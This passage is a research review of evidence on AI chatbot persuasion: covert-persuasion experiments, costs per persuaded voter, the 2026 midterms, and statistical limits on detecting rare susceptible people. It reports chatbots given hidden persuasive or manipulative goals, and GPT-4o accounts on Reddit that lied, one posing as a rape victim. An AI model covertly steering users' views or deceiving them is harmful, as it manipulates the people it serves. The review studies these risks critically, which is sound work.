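| Hackenburg and colleagues, British political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Velez and colleagues, social media pilot | 9 weeks | 16%, no longer clearly above zero |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, contest with experts | 5–10 months | 14% |

In the contest with experts, the chatbots' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 in the months after a 14-minute chat. The remaining effect was detectable but no longer large, while the human persuaders' effect had disappeared.

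The field data show a similar pattern. Among participants who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues warn against reading this as causal, since people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from people who don't. If the estimate is roughly right, delay explains much of the gap. A company that cared only about an election could save its arguments for the last few days before the vote.

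### How much more could a determined company do?

The researchers picked an issue on which opinions should move easily, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. Payments and added features also produced more openings than ordinary use would. Politics rarely comes up unprompted. About 0.7% of conversations on their service concerned the midterm elections, and in an Anthropic sample they cite from late September 2026, requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude.

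On the other hand, the instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers relied on it alone. They did not feed the chatbot biased sources or train the models to persuade. Such training can add a couple of points out of 100 for some models, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. Participants had known the service for only four weeks and knew they might see persuasive material. The researchers tested only one policy and cancelled a second follow-up survey because the first effect was so small.

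The experiment's design also limits what it can show, because the chatbot argued against each participant's existing view, except for a few neutral participants who were assigned a side at random. The experiment therefore measured how well the chatbot changed people's minds. It provides little evidence about how far a chatbot can strengthen a belief someone already half holds, which is closer to what happens when it agrees with a user's suspicions.

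A company could drop the restraint and argue more often or more forcefully, but its users might notice. Even the restrained version made participants rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.12 SD each. It also made them slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, though they did not use it any less during the eight weeks. After the open conversation, the ratings of bias and persuasive intent rose at least ten times as much. Velez and colleagues conclude that effective persuasion is hard to hide, and that outside auditors could catch it by checking whether a chatbot's answers to the same questions change. That seems right for a political slant applied to millions of users, but an audit would be much less likely to catch a slant that appeared only for a few chosen people.

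### What it costs to persuade one voter

A campaign can pay people to talk with its chatbot instead of waiting for a topic to come up. To get the estimate that Simon cites, Chen and colleagues divided the cost of reaching one person by the chance that the contact changes that person's mind. They define a "persuaded voter" as one additional person who supports a policy about a month later, which is easier to achieve than a changed vote.

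The researchers considered three ways of recruiting people to talk to chatbots. They ran advertisements on Meta inviting users to chat, ran similar ones that offered $1 for doing so, and calculated the cost of recruiting on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. For ordinary campaigning, they used the price of YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
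|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement plus $1 | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |

The published version puts the top of the chatbot range at $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*.

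The result depends on the third column. In the survey experiment, the video advertisement and the chatbot both had a lasting effect of about 5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would survive in real life, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. They used the lowest answer for the video but assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. At the median answer, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots, though the more persuasive models that came later would lower the chatbot's cost somewhat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the two differently and may have overstated what the chatbot can do. Their figures suggest that nobody yet knows which method is cheaper.

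The researchers doubt that a campaign could reach enough people with a chatbot. If every active American user of Prolific talked with it, it would persuade about 5,500 of them. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the paid advertisement and 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to half of all American adults would persuade about 57,000 voters, and perhaps fewer if people trusted the sponsor less than a university. That is enough to decide a very close state but would barely change the national vote.

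### What can the 2026 midterms show?

Tadepalli argues that the results of the November 2026 American elections show AI did little to persuade voters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. If the advertisements had changed minds, Tadepalli reasons, Republicans should have gained ground late and beaten their polls. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

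I don't think election results can support such a strong conclusion. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and they might have done worse. Without AI, the campaigns would presumably have spent much of the money on ordinary advertisements, so the result could at most show whether advertisements made with AI work better than those. It shows almost nothing about conversations with chatbots, which is what the experiments tested.

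Another problem with the argument from the polls is that polling errors can reflect only pollsters' mistakes and what happened after the last interviews. If an AI advertisement won someone over in September, an October poll would have correctly recorded their new preference.

Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, reports that national polls in the last three weeks of the campaign had Democrats about 9 points ahead, while the party was on course to win the House vote by about 14. Morris attributes most of the miss to the models that pollsters use to guess who will vote. Morris and Nir (2026), in *How the polls underestimated the Democrats*, also blame these models and point to a surge of new and infrequent voters. Polls had missed by about three points in the other direction in 2016, before today's chatbots existed, and again in 2024, according to an article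 in *The Atlantic* quoted in Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026). The best estimate for the effect of covert persuasion is about a point, which would be undetectable among errors of this size.

The turnout explanation does not quite rule out AI, since persuasion can also get people to vote who would otherwise have stayed home. Democrats used chatbots too. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but whose campaign used chatbots to text voters. Someone looking for AI persuasion could credit it with the Democrats' surprising strength, on evidence about as good as Tadepalli's.

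Tadepalli's better evidence is how voters responded to these texts, which directly measures whether they were paying attention. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand targeted. An hour is a demanding standard, since the experiments needed only 10 or 15 minutes, but even 1.7% is a tiny audience. People in the trade disagree about whether it will grow. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some call AI texting revolutionary for campaigns, while others consider political texts a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

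Tadepalli also points to covert foreign propaganda. In its first report on operations that used ChatGPT, OpenAI described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These cases are fairly old, and the operations a company catches may be clumsier than those it misses. Still, the five cases fit the reply rates and the field experiment, in which the first difficulty was getting anyone to see the message.

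### Weighing the laboratory against the world

Linch (2026) weighed both kinds of evidence in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026. Linch guessed that AI's persuasive ability lies between that of the median person and that of the median professional, such as a salesperson making sales. The experiments alone would suggest a higher estimate, but Linch gave more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to achieve in the world. Linch was moderately uncertain and noted that research lags behind the newest models.

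Whether this estimate is too low depends on what counts as persuasion. Linch defines it very broadly, to include winning attention, building relationships and deceiving people. By that definition, a system that argues brilliantly but cannot get anyone to listen is a mediocre persuader. Experiments are a better guide than this estimate to how persuasive AI is once someone is listening, and in them chatbots have been more persuasive than every group of humans that researchers have tested in text conversations.

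Linch also describes a case in which a model did better outside the laboratory. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The ratings placed the model at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich then ran GPT-4o on the forum itself through anonymous accounts, without telling its members, and it reached the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. The accounts lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. The two percentiles measure different things, since contractors judged the quality of the writing while forum members reported whether they had changed their minds. The forum is also unusual because its members come for an argument, so the model did not have to win their attention first.

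## Do some people respond much more than others, and can experiments tell?

The best evidence, which concerns political advertisements, suggests that persuasion researchers were mostly wrong to expect, as they often have, that a few people account for most of an average effect. They expected this because they believed that a message works only on the right person at the right moment. Experiments with chatbots have also found fairly modest differences between kinds of people. But these experiments could not have detected a tiny group of people who respond extremely strongly, and most of the reasons for this limitation apply to almost any experiment.

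### Fifty-nine experiments on campaign advertisements

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports an experiment repeated throughout the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, the polling company YouGov recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch either recent campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. Everyone then rated the candidate on a five-point scale and said how they intended to vote. By election day the researchers had tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The method stayed the same throughout, whereas earlier studies had used such different methods that nobody could tell whether their results differed because of the voters or the methods.

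The average advertisement moved the candidate's rating by 0.05 points in the intended direction. It moved votes by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Estimates from a thousand people vary by chance, so the researchers used a random-effects meta-analysis, which estimates how much the true effects differ after allowing for that variation. They estimated a standard deviation of 0.07 points for ratings and 2 percentage points for votes. If most effects lie within two standard deviations of the average, the best advertisements moved ratings by about 0.2 points and votes by nearly 5 percentage points. The effect on ratings is small. Five percentage points would decide many elections, but the estimate of the spread is so uncertain that the data are also compatible with no spread.

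Different kinds of voter also responded similarly. Independents were no easier to persuade than partisans, and people in battleground states responded about as much as everyone else. Democrats did respond more to advertisements favouring their own side (0.11 points) than to those favouring Republicans (−0.03), but Republicans responded about equally to both.

*Errata*, a list of eight corrections to the article, leaves these averages and SDs unchanged but corrects a P value that made the effects look more uniform than they were. Coppock and colleagues had divided voters by party and state and tested whether the effects differed at all. The P value is the probability of finding at least this much variation if every true effect were the same. For votes, the article gave 0.96, which would mean there was hardly any variation to explain, but the correct value is 0.0961. For candidate ratings,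 the P value is 0.0002, so the effects almost certainly differed, with an SD of about 0.15 points. Even so, an effect two SDs above the average would be only about a third of a point on a five-point scale.

The experiments also suggest why researchers came to expect large differences. If journals had published only the statistically significant results on ratings, readers would have seen one advertisement with a large intended effect, 0.43 points after the correction, and three that backfired. Theorists could then have tried to explain why the first one worked so well. But all four results look mostly like luck when considered with the other 55.

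### Why similar averages do not mean similar people

Coppock and colleagues conclude that advertising effects vary little from person to person or from advertisement to advertisement. Their experiments support the claim about advertisements much better than the claim about people. Each of the 59 results is already an average over hundreds of viewers, so comparing them can only show whether the averages differ.

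Suppose that 2% of viewers are highly suggestible and move 2.5 points after any advertisement, while nobody else moves. Apart from chance variation, every experiment would show the same average effect of 0.05 points, even though the effects on individuals ranged from nothing to more than half the scale. If suggestible people were equally common among Democrats, Republicans and independents, dividing the sample by party would not reveal them either.

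The experiments rule out large effects that cancelled out between the parties, or between battleground states and the rest, because these would have appeared as differences between group averages. There could still be a susceptible group defined by something the researchers did not ask about. They left out traits such as personality and interest in politics because they chose to pay for many short surveys instead of a few long ones.

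The hypothetical 2% are implausible for a single advertisement, since few people would change their view of a presidential candidate that much after watching one. A similar group is more plausible after months of private conversation.

### Who responds more to a chatbot?

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland for *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. To look for susceptible voters, they then used a causal forest, a method that searches many traits for those associated with larger or smaller treatment effects.

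The program takes a random portion of the participants and searches for the yes-or-no question, such as whether they are over 50, that best separates people with larger effects from people with smaller ones. It divides the participants by their answers, then repeats the search within each group until the groups are small. In each final group, the average outcome of the treated people minus that of the untreated people estimates the effect for people of that kind. Statisticians call this branching series of questions a tree. A single tree depends too much on who happened to be in the sample, so the program grows many trees from different random portions and combines their estimates.

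A search this flexible will also find patterns in noise, so Lin and colleagues built the forest with data from some participants and estimated the effects on others. In Canada, the forest used 19 facts about each person, such as age, income, belief in God and warmth towards the main parties. General trust in AI predicted the effect best, with larger effects among people who trusted AI more. In Poland, the best predictor was age, with smaller effects among older people.

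These findings are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. The analysis was exploratory, and the Canadian forest used data from only about 770 people. The leading trait also differed between the two countries, which could reflect a real difference or chance. As Nature Asia (2025) points out, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Trust might matter more when a chatbot gives no such warning, but these experiments could not test that.

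A causal forest also estimates averages, not each person's own effect. For a 30-year-old man who trusts AI, it estimates the average effect among people who gave similar answers, which would not reveal a few very susceptible people among them. None of the 19 facts concerned mental health or loneliness, so the program could not directly identify people by either.

Some apparent differences in susceptibility come from the measuring scale. In the American experiment, Harris supporters said they were more likely to vote after talking with a chatbot that favoured Harris than after talking with one that favoured Trump. The difference was 5.2 points among those who had initially rated their likelihood of voting below 100%, and 0.5 points among those who had rated it at 100%. People already at 100% had no room to rise, so the smaller difference does not show that they were harder to influence.

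Other differences are estimated from very few people. In an experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the chatbot moved 99 strong opponents 14.8 points towards the proposal (confidence interval 6.0 to 23.7) and 209 strong supporters 5.6 points against it (2.3 to 8.9). The estimated effect is much larger for opponents, but the intervals overlap.

### Why comparing groups takes so many people

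In the field experiment on covert persuasion, Velez and colleagues chose 17 subgroups in advance. Even if covert persuasion had no effect on anyone, 17 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive on average. Effects were larger among people who had used the service most before the experiment and among those who reported moderate use of AI, but the researchers could not distinguish most of the differences between subgroups from chance. People who trusted the chatbot moved by 0.060 SD, nearly three times the 0.021 SD among people who did not, but a gap at least that large would arise 38% of the time if trust made no difference.

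The comparison is so imprecise because each group has only half the participants, and the difference between the groups contains the errors of both. An estimate's standard error measures how far it typically strays from the truth by chance, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of people. It was 0.018 SD for the whole experiment and would be about 0.025 for each half. The standard error of the difference between the halves is then about 0.036, twice the original. Estimating the difference as precisely as the overall effect would have required four times as many participants. If the difference is only half as large as the overall effect, the sample would have to quadruple again to keep the error as small relative to the difference, which gives the factor of 16 that Gelman and colleagues mention.

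The problem is worse for small groups. A group that made up 1% of this sample would have had about 26 members, and the standard error for the effect on them would have been about 0.18 SD. If covert persuasion had moved them by 0.36 SD, as much as the open conversation moved the average participant, the researchers would have had only about an even chance of detecting it.

Even a real difference in how much two groups move may not reflect a difference in susceptibility. Covert argument seemed to move opponents of universal basic income more than supporters (0.057 SD compared with 0.022), but in the open conversation supporters moved more (0.42 SD compared with 0.22). The covert difference probably arose because arguments for the policy were easier to slip in than arguments against it. The policy came up in an average of 3.0 conversations for opponents and 1.8 for supporters.

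*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a more general version of this difficulty. Everyone who watches an advertisement sees the same thing, but each participant in a conversation helps to shape it. Fresh and Shin imagine a researcher who randomly assigns a therapist and an internet troll to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down and the troll trades insults with it, so they have very different conversations despite being in the same group. The experiment still measures the average effect of assigning people to that chatbot, but it cannot show how the troll would have responded to the therapist's conversation. So if a few users respond badly to a chatbot, an experimenter cannot easily tell whether they are more susceptible or had worse conversations.

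### Small gains from personalisation

If people differed greatly in which arguments persuade them, a chatbot given information about its audience should be much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in their British experiments by giving some chatbots the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and training others on conversations that included personal details such as age, gender and party. They also used a separate model, trained with the same details, to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. Across all methods, personalisation added 0.43 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

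In Poland, Lin and colleagues compared a personalised chatbot with a non-personalised one. With personalisation, people who heard the case for one candidate ended up 9.9 points apart from people who heard the case for the other. Without it, the gap was 1.6 points smaller, but the confidence interval ran from 6.0 points smaller to 2.9 points larger.

Some research has found larger gains. Akbulut and colleagues cite 2024 research by Matz and colleagues, in which AI messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. They suggest that studies disagree partly because they define personalisation differently.

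Small gains from tailoring suggest that much the same arguments work on most people. They are weaker evidence on whether some people are much easier to persuade than others, because a very suggestible person may respond as strongly to a generic argument as to a tailored one. Even an untailored chatbot adapts once the user starts replying, so these experiments mostly measured the value of knowing about someone in advance. The chatbots had some demographic facts and a stated opinion, much less than months of conversation could reveal.

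### Differences between subjects and countries

Akbulut and colleagues' manipulation study at Google DeepMind provides the widest comparison across settings. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, investment and health. About a third of the participants read one-sided arguments on cards. Another third talked with a version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to favour a risky fund. The rest talked with a version that was also instructed to use manipulative tactics. The researchers counted how many people had strengthened or reversed their view, and how many would act on it, for example by investing part of a bonus payment.

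Compared with the cards, the chatbot was most effective on investment and least effective on health. On health, people who talked with the version not instructed to manipulate were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards. The health cards contained reviews from supposed focus groups and were unusually persuasive, so the chatbot had more to beat. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because of its built-in safeguards. The results therefore don't establish that people are less gullible about health.

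Outcomes in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while more than half of the comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. Indian participants were more likely to act on health and policy even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not hold in another. That is probably right, but these tests combined the conditions within each country, so they compare how often people did things such as sign a petition, not how much the chatbot contributed. If Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions in general, the same difference would appear without any AI.

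In the policy experiments, instructing the chatbot to manipulate people raised the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3% but did not significantly change outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change of belief, while attempts to turn people against another group correlated with more. Fresh and Shin stress that each participant helps to shape the conversation, which makes these correlations hard to interpret. For example, a chatbot may appeal to guilt mainly with people who are already resisting it.

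Akbulut and colleagues did not study settings such as mental health, companionship and romance, and they leave the study of how vulnerable people are exploited to future research. They found that effects vary between ordinary settings, but their results do not show how large the effects can become in the settings that cause most concern.

### What no experiment can settle about individuals

Better measurement and larger samples would help with most of these problems, but even a perfect experiment with millions of participants could not show exactly how many people a conversation won over and how many it drove away. Suppose that 30% of the control group support a policy and 51% of the treatment group do. (Velez and colleagues found this gap of 21 percentage points after an open conversation, but the 30% is made up.) As in the earlier drug example, the conversation may have won over more than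 21 people in every hundred and lost the support of others.

People fall into four types, depending on what they would answer with and without the conversation. Both columns below fit the experiment's results exactly.

| Out of 100 people | If the conversation drives nobody away | If it drives away as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Support the policy either way | 30 | 0 |
| Support it only after the conversation (won over) | 21 | 51 |
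| Support it only without the conversation (driven away) | 0 | 30 |
| Oppose it either way | 49 | 19 |

The experiment determines only the difference between two of these rows:

share won over − share driven away = 51% − 30% = 21%

The conversation can drive away only people who would otherwise have supported the policy, so the share driven away is at most 30%. The share won over may therefore be anywhere from 21% to 51%. More participants would make the 30% and the 51% more precise but would not narrow this range, because no one is in both groups.

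Researchers can narrow the range by assuming that the conversation drives nobody away, in which case it has won over exactly 21%. This assumption is often reasonable, but it seems to have been false for the flyers in North Carolina that apparently pushed white voters towards the governor.

Asking people their views before the conversation as well as after it can help more. Suppose nobody in the control group changes their answer between the two surveys. Of every 100 people in the treatment group, 30 support the policy at first and 70 oppose it. After the conversation, 2 of the supporters oppose it and 23 of the opponents support it. Since nobody would have changed without the conversation, it must have won over 23% of the group and driven away 2%. In real surveys, some people always change their answers for no obvious reason, so researchers can rarely be this exact.

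When opinions are measured on a 100-point scale, comparing the spread of answers in the treatment and control groups can show that effects differ between people. If everyone moves by the same amount, the spread is the same in both groups. If the standard deviation (SD) is 25 in the control group and 28 in the treatment group, the effects must differ between people, with an SD of at least 3 points. In theory, their SD could be as high as 53, if the people who would have given the highest answers gave the lowest instead.

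### How a rare, strong effect disappears

Hardly anyone believes that a chatbot drives away 30% of people. Those who worry about tail harm usually have much smaller numbers in mind. Suppose that covert persuasion moves one person in 10,000 by 3 SD and has no effect on anyone else. In the field experiment, 3 SD is roughly the distance from one end of the opinion scale to the other. The average effect would be:

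3 SD ÷ 10,000 = 0.0003 SD

A chatbot that completely reversed the views of one user in 10,000 could have an average effect of only about 0.0003 SD. The standard error in the field experiment was 0.018 SD, which is 60 times as large. To have a good chance of detecting such a small average effect, the researchers would have needed about 70 million participants instead of 2,566. Yet if 100 million people used this chatbot, it would completely reverse the views of 10,000 of them.

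The study probably included no such person. Of the people assigned to covert persuasion, 1,154 answered the final survey, and the chance that at least one of them was such a rare case is about 11%. If one was, the researchers could have noticed a very large change in that person's answers. But they could not have told whether the chatbot caused it or the person clicked carelessly or changed their mind for some other reason.

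The experiment does limit how common strong effects can be. The confidence interval for the average effect tops out at 0.069 SD. If nobody moved in the opposite direction, an average that size means at most about 2.3% of people can have moved by 3 SD or more.

### When a study finds no cases

Researchers can also count cases of rare harm directly. If a study of n people finds none, the highest plausible rate is about 3/n, by the rule of three.

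The rule follows from a short calculation. If each of n people independently has probability p of suffering the harm, the probability that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if the true rate were higher than 3/n, a study of n people would have less than a 5% chance of finding no cases.

The rule would give the following results for three of the AI studies if the researchers had looked for some harm and found no cases.

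| Study | People | Highest plausible rate | Cases at that rate among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, covert persuasion group | 1,422 | 1 in 470 | 210,000 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 | 1 in 3,400 | 30,000 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | 1 in 26,000 | 3,900 |

The table overstates what the two larger studies can rule out, because it counts all participants, including those who never had a persuasive conversation. Even with that count, the largest study could rule out only rates above about 1 in 26,000, and only for a harm that the researchers had measured. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with political statements. Those answers don't show how many participants stopped taking a medication or lost touch with reality, so the study places no limit on how often such things happen.

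The rule also applies to ordinary life only as far as the study resembles it, and researchers have ethical reasons to make a study safer. Velez and colleagues set up a system that alerted them to unsafe exchanges so they could respond. In their social media pilot, they instructed the chatbot to stop arguing if a user showed signs of distress. About a fifth of the participants in the main experiment did not answer the final survey, and anyone a chatbot had seriously harmed might well have been among them.

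Most kinds of severe harm also happen to people who never use a chatbot, so a large study will usually find some cases, and researchers have to compare the rate among people who used the chatbot with the rate among people who didn't. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would have a mental health crisis during the study anyway, and that the chatbot doubles this rate. The researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the usual rate were one in 10,000, they would need about 235,000 in each group. The total would be roughly six times the number of people Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

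## Are averages the wrong measure of media effects?

Comparing two groups cannot show how any one person responded, but if an effect comes and goes, researchers can estimate each person's response better by measuring that person many times. Patti Valkenburg and colleagues in Amsterdam have done this with teenagers and social media. They argue that average effects look small partly because they combine teenagers whom social media helps, harms and barely affects. Their critics agree that people differ, but object that the team's best-known percentages do not show how many teenagers fall into each category. The dispute matters for AI persuasion because people who fear rare, severe harms often make the same argument about averages as Valkenburg's team.

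### A theory of who is susceptible

Gitlin thought media researchers were looking for the wrong kind of effect. Valkenburg and Peter (2013), in *The Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model*, were more concerned that researchers had no agreed account of whom media affect and how. Pooled analyses of violent video games and aggression, for example, had found correlations of only 0.08 to 0.19. Valkenburg and Peter accepted that such effects might really be small, or that researchers measured media use badly, which makes real effects look weaker. But they suspected that poor theory was also to blame, and proposed a model with four claims:

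- Media effects depend on a person's disposition (such as personality, beliefs and mood), stage of development and social surroundings.
- Media work through what happens in people while they watch or read, which includes thought, emotion and physical arousal.
- The traits that make people susceptible to some material also lead them to choose it.
- The effects feed back, changing what people choose next and how they respond to it.

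A teenager with aggressive tendencies, for example, may pick violent games, react to them more strongly than others, become more aggressive and then play more. An experimenter who gives everybody the same game would average this teenager's response with those of many people who would never have chosen it. The model also predicts larger effects when friends and family agree with a message, and smaller ones when they contradict it.

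Valkenburg and Peter found strong evidence that traits guide which media people choose, but weaker evidence that the same traits increase the media's effects. Their model includes so many factors that almost any pattern of differences would fit it. *Finding orchids in a field of dandelions* (2015) adds that most researchers already believed media affect young people differently, but often did not study those differences.

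### From repeated surveys to one estimate per person

For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) recruited 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 from a Dutch secondary school. Six times a day for a week, an app prompted them to report how happy they felt, from 1 to 7, and how they had used social media in the past hour. Passive use meant reading messages or looking at other people's posts, and active use meant sending or posting something. The pupils completed 2,155 surveys, about 35 each.

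Leaving out some adjustments, such as for active use, the researchers got from these surveys to an estimate for each pupil as follows:

1. They compared a pupil's happiness after an hour with passive use to the same pupil's happiness after an hour without it. If a girl averaged 5.2 after passive use and 5.6 otherwise, her difference would be −0.4 points. Her family's income or a generally gloomy temperament could not explain this, since she is compared only with herself.
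2. They moved each pupil's estimate towards the average for all pupils, because 35 surveys leave a lot of room for chance. If the average were +0.2 and their model gave it the same weight as the girl's own surveys, her estimate would become −0.1. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and it moves an estimate further when a person has provided less information.
3. They converted the estimates to a standard scale, similar to a correlation, and sorted the pupils by size of effect.

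The result is a person-specific effect, estimated for one individual from many repeated measurements. On average, passive use made no detectable difference to happiness, but individual estimates ranged from −0.24 to 0.68. Beyens and colleagues treated anything between −0.10 and 0.10 as little or no effect. By that standard, 44% of pupils felt neither better nor worse after passive use, 46% felt better and 10% felt worse.

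These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.20 instead, 59% would have counted as unaffected, 38% as better off and 3% as worse off. The 10% originally counted as worse off were about six pupils.

The estimates are associations and may not be effects. Comparing a girl with herself does not account for things that change from hour to hour. If she scrolls mostly when she is bored, the boredom may be why she is less happy afterward.

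Beyens and colleagues tested 12 associations, and only two differed detectably from pupil to pupil. The tests covered active and passive use, on all platforms together and on Instagram and WhatsApp separately, and looked at both whether pupils had used them and for how long. One of the two was time spent passively on Instagram, where 74% of pupils showed little or no association, 17% felt better with more time and 9% felt worse. With only 63 pupils, the study could easily have missed real differences, but the evidence is patchier than the article's title suggests.

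The group's later studies were much larger. *Social media use and adolescents' self-esteem* (Valkenburg et al., 2021) followed 387 teenagers for three weeks and collected 34,930 surveys. With the same cut-off of 0.10, 88% of the teenagers showed little or no effect on self-esteem, 4% a positive effect and 8% a negative one.

### How noise sorts identical people

Suppose that scrolling makes no difference to any of 1,000 teenagers. Their happiness still varies for other reasons, with a standard deviation of one point. Each teenager answers 35 surveys, 23 of them after scrolling and 12 not, which is roughly the proportion in the Dutch study. The standard error of the difference between a teenager's two averages is:

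√(1/23 + 1/12) ≈ 0.36 points

A researcher now labels everyone with a difference above 0.2 points "helped" and everyone below −0.2 "harmed". (In this example, 0.2 points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10.) By chance alone, about 287 teenagers will be labelled helped and 287 harmed, although scrolling did nothing to any of them. More surveys reduce the problem, but slowly:

| Surveys per teenager | Standard error (points) | Labelled "helped" | Labelled "harmed" |
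|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.36 | 287 | 287 |
| 126 | 0.19 | 144 | 144 |
| 350 | 0.11 | 38 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |

If the researcher repeated the 35-survey study a month later, only about 82 of the 287 "harmed" teenagers would get the same label again.

Beyens and colleagues sorted their pupils less crudely, using partial pooling, which would usually pull nearly all of the estimates close to the average if the teenagers were identical. They also tested whether a model in which pupils differ fits the data better than one in which they don't. For the two associations that varied, the improvement was too large to attribute easily to chance. The case for real differences rests on that test. The percentages add little to it, because a researcher can produce similar ones from people who do not differ at all.

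### What the percentages can and cannot mean

*Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research* (Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski, 2025) reanalyses the data on the 63 pupils. Its first objection is that the original percentages treat each pupil's estimate as exact. The reanalysis calculated a 95% interval for each pupil and checked whether it lay entirely above 0.14 points or entirely below -0.14, because 0.14 points is roughly the smallest change in happiness that people notice. Only one pupil's interval did, and that association was positive. For the other 62, the data could not establish whether passive use made a noticeable difference.

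The percentages are also a poor guide to teenagers in general. Partial pooling moves the estimates closer together, so they vary less than the true associations do. In the reanalysis, the estimates for individual pupils had a standard deviation of 0.27 points, while the model's estimate of the standard deviation in the population was 0.42. Vuorre and colleagues therefore calculated the population shares from a bell curve with that larger spread and the model's average of 0.17.

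| Association with passive use | Beyens and colleagues, pupils | Vuorre and colleagues, pupils | Vuorre and colleagues, population (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels worse | 10% | 0% | 23% (8–39%) |
| Little or no difference | 44% | 0% | 24% (17–37%) |
| Feels better | 46% | 2% | 53% (36–69%) |
| Inconclusive | not reported | 98% | does not apply |

The critics' own method more than doubles the estimated share who feel worse (last column), although the two teams used slightly different cut-offs. Their reanalysis therefore still indicates that teenagers probably respond differently, but it shows that a study of this size cannot establish which of them feel worse, or even roughly how many do.

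Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024), in *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?*, had earlier worked through the figures for time spent on Instagram. For each extra five minutes of passive use, happiness was higher by 0.06 points on average, with a standard deviation between people of 0.24. If the associations follow a bell curve, 95% of people fall in this range:

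0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.24 = −0.41 to 0.53 points

They then asked whether this variation matters, using two thresholds that they admit are arbitrary. About 22% of people would differ from the average by more than 0.3 points, which they thought could count as noteworthy. But only about seven people in 100,000 would have an association as large as one point, and most of them would be happier. The article gives this share as 0.00007%, which seems to be the proportion with a percent sign added by mistake.

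That second result depends on the choice of five minutes. If the relationship were a straight line, which Johannes and colleagues doubt, 20 extra minutes would take almost a third of people past one point.

The bell curve is also least reliable at its extremes. A sample of 63 pupils is too small to show whether 7 or 700 people in 100,000 react very strongly. Assuming a bell curve is reasonable for estimating how much most people differ, but it largely leaves out the possibility of a small, unusually vulnerable group, which is what concerns people worried about rare, severe harm.

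### Is it news that people differ?

The critics doubt that the Amsterdam group's percentages would be very informative even if the group had calculated them perfectly. Johannes and colleagues point out that almost every effect in psychology varies between people, and Vuorre and colleagues add that no theory of social media had predicted identical effects for everyone. Finding some variation therefore doesn't help us choose between theories. Johannes and colleagues also think it more likely that the typical effect is close to zero, with some random variation around it, than that large benefits and harms happen to cancel out.

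They think researchers should decide whether to study groups or individuals. To learn about groups, researchers can look for moderators, which are traits or circumstances that predict a larger or smaller effect. They should choose these in advance, based on theory, to limit false positives. To learn about an individual, they may need hundreds of measurements of that person, or long interviews. A statement such as "10% felt worse" serves neither purpose, because it doesn't identify any individual and isn't a sound estimate for the population.

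Vuorre and colleagues also object to the causal language in this research. Estimated effects may differ between teenagers because of when they use social media. Suppose that scrolling affects neither of two boys, but one scrolls while relaxing with friends and the other when he is lonely. The first will appear to benefit and the second to suffer. More surveys would make both estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

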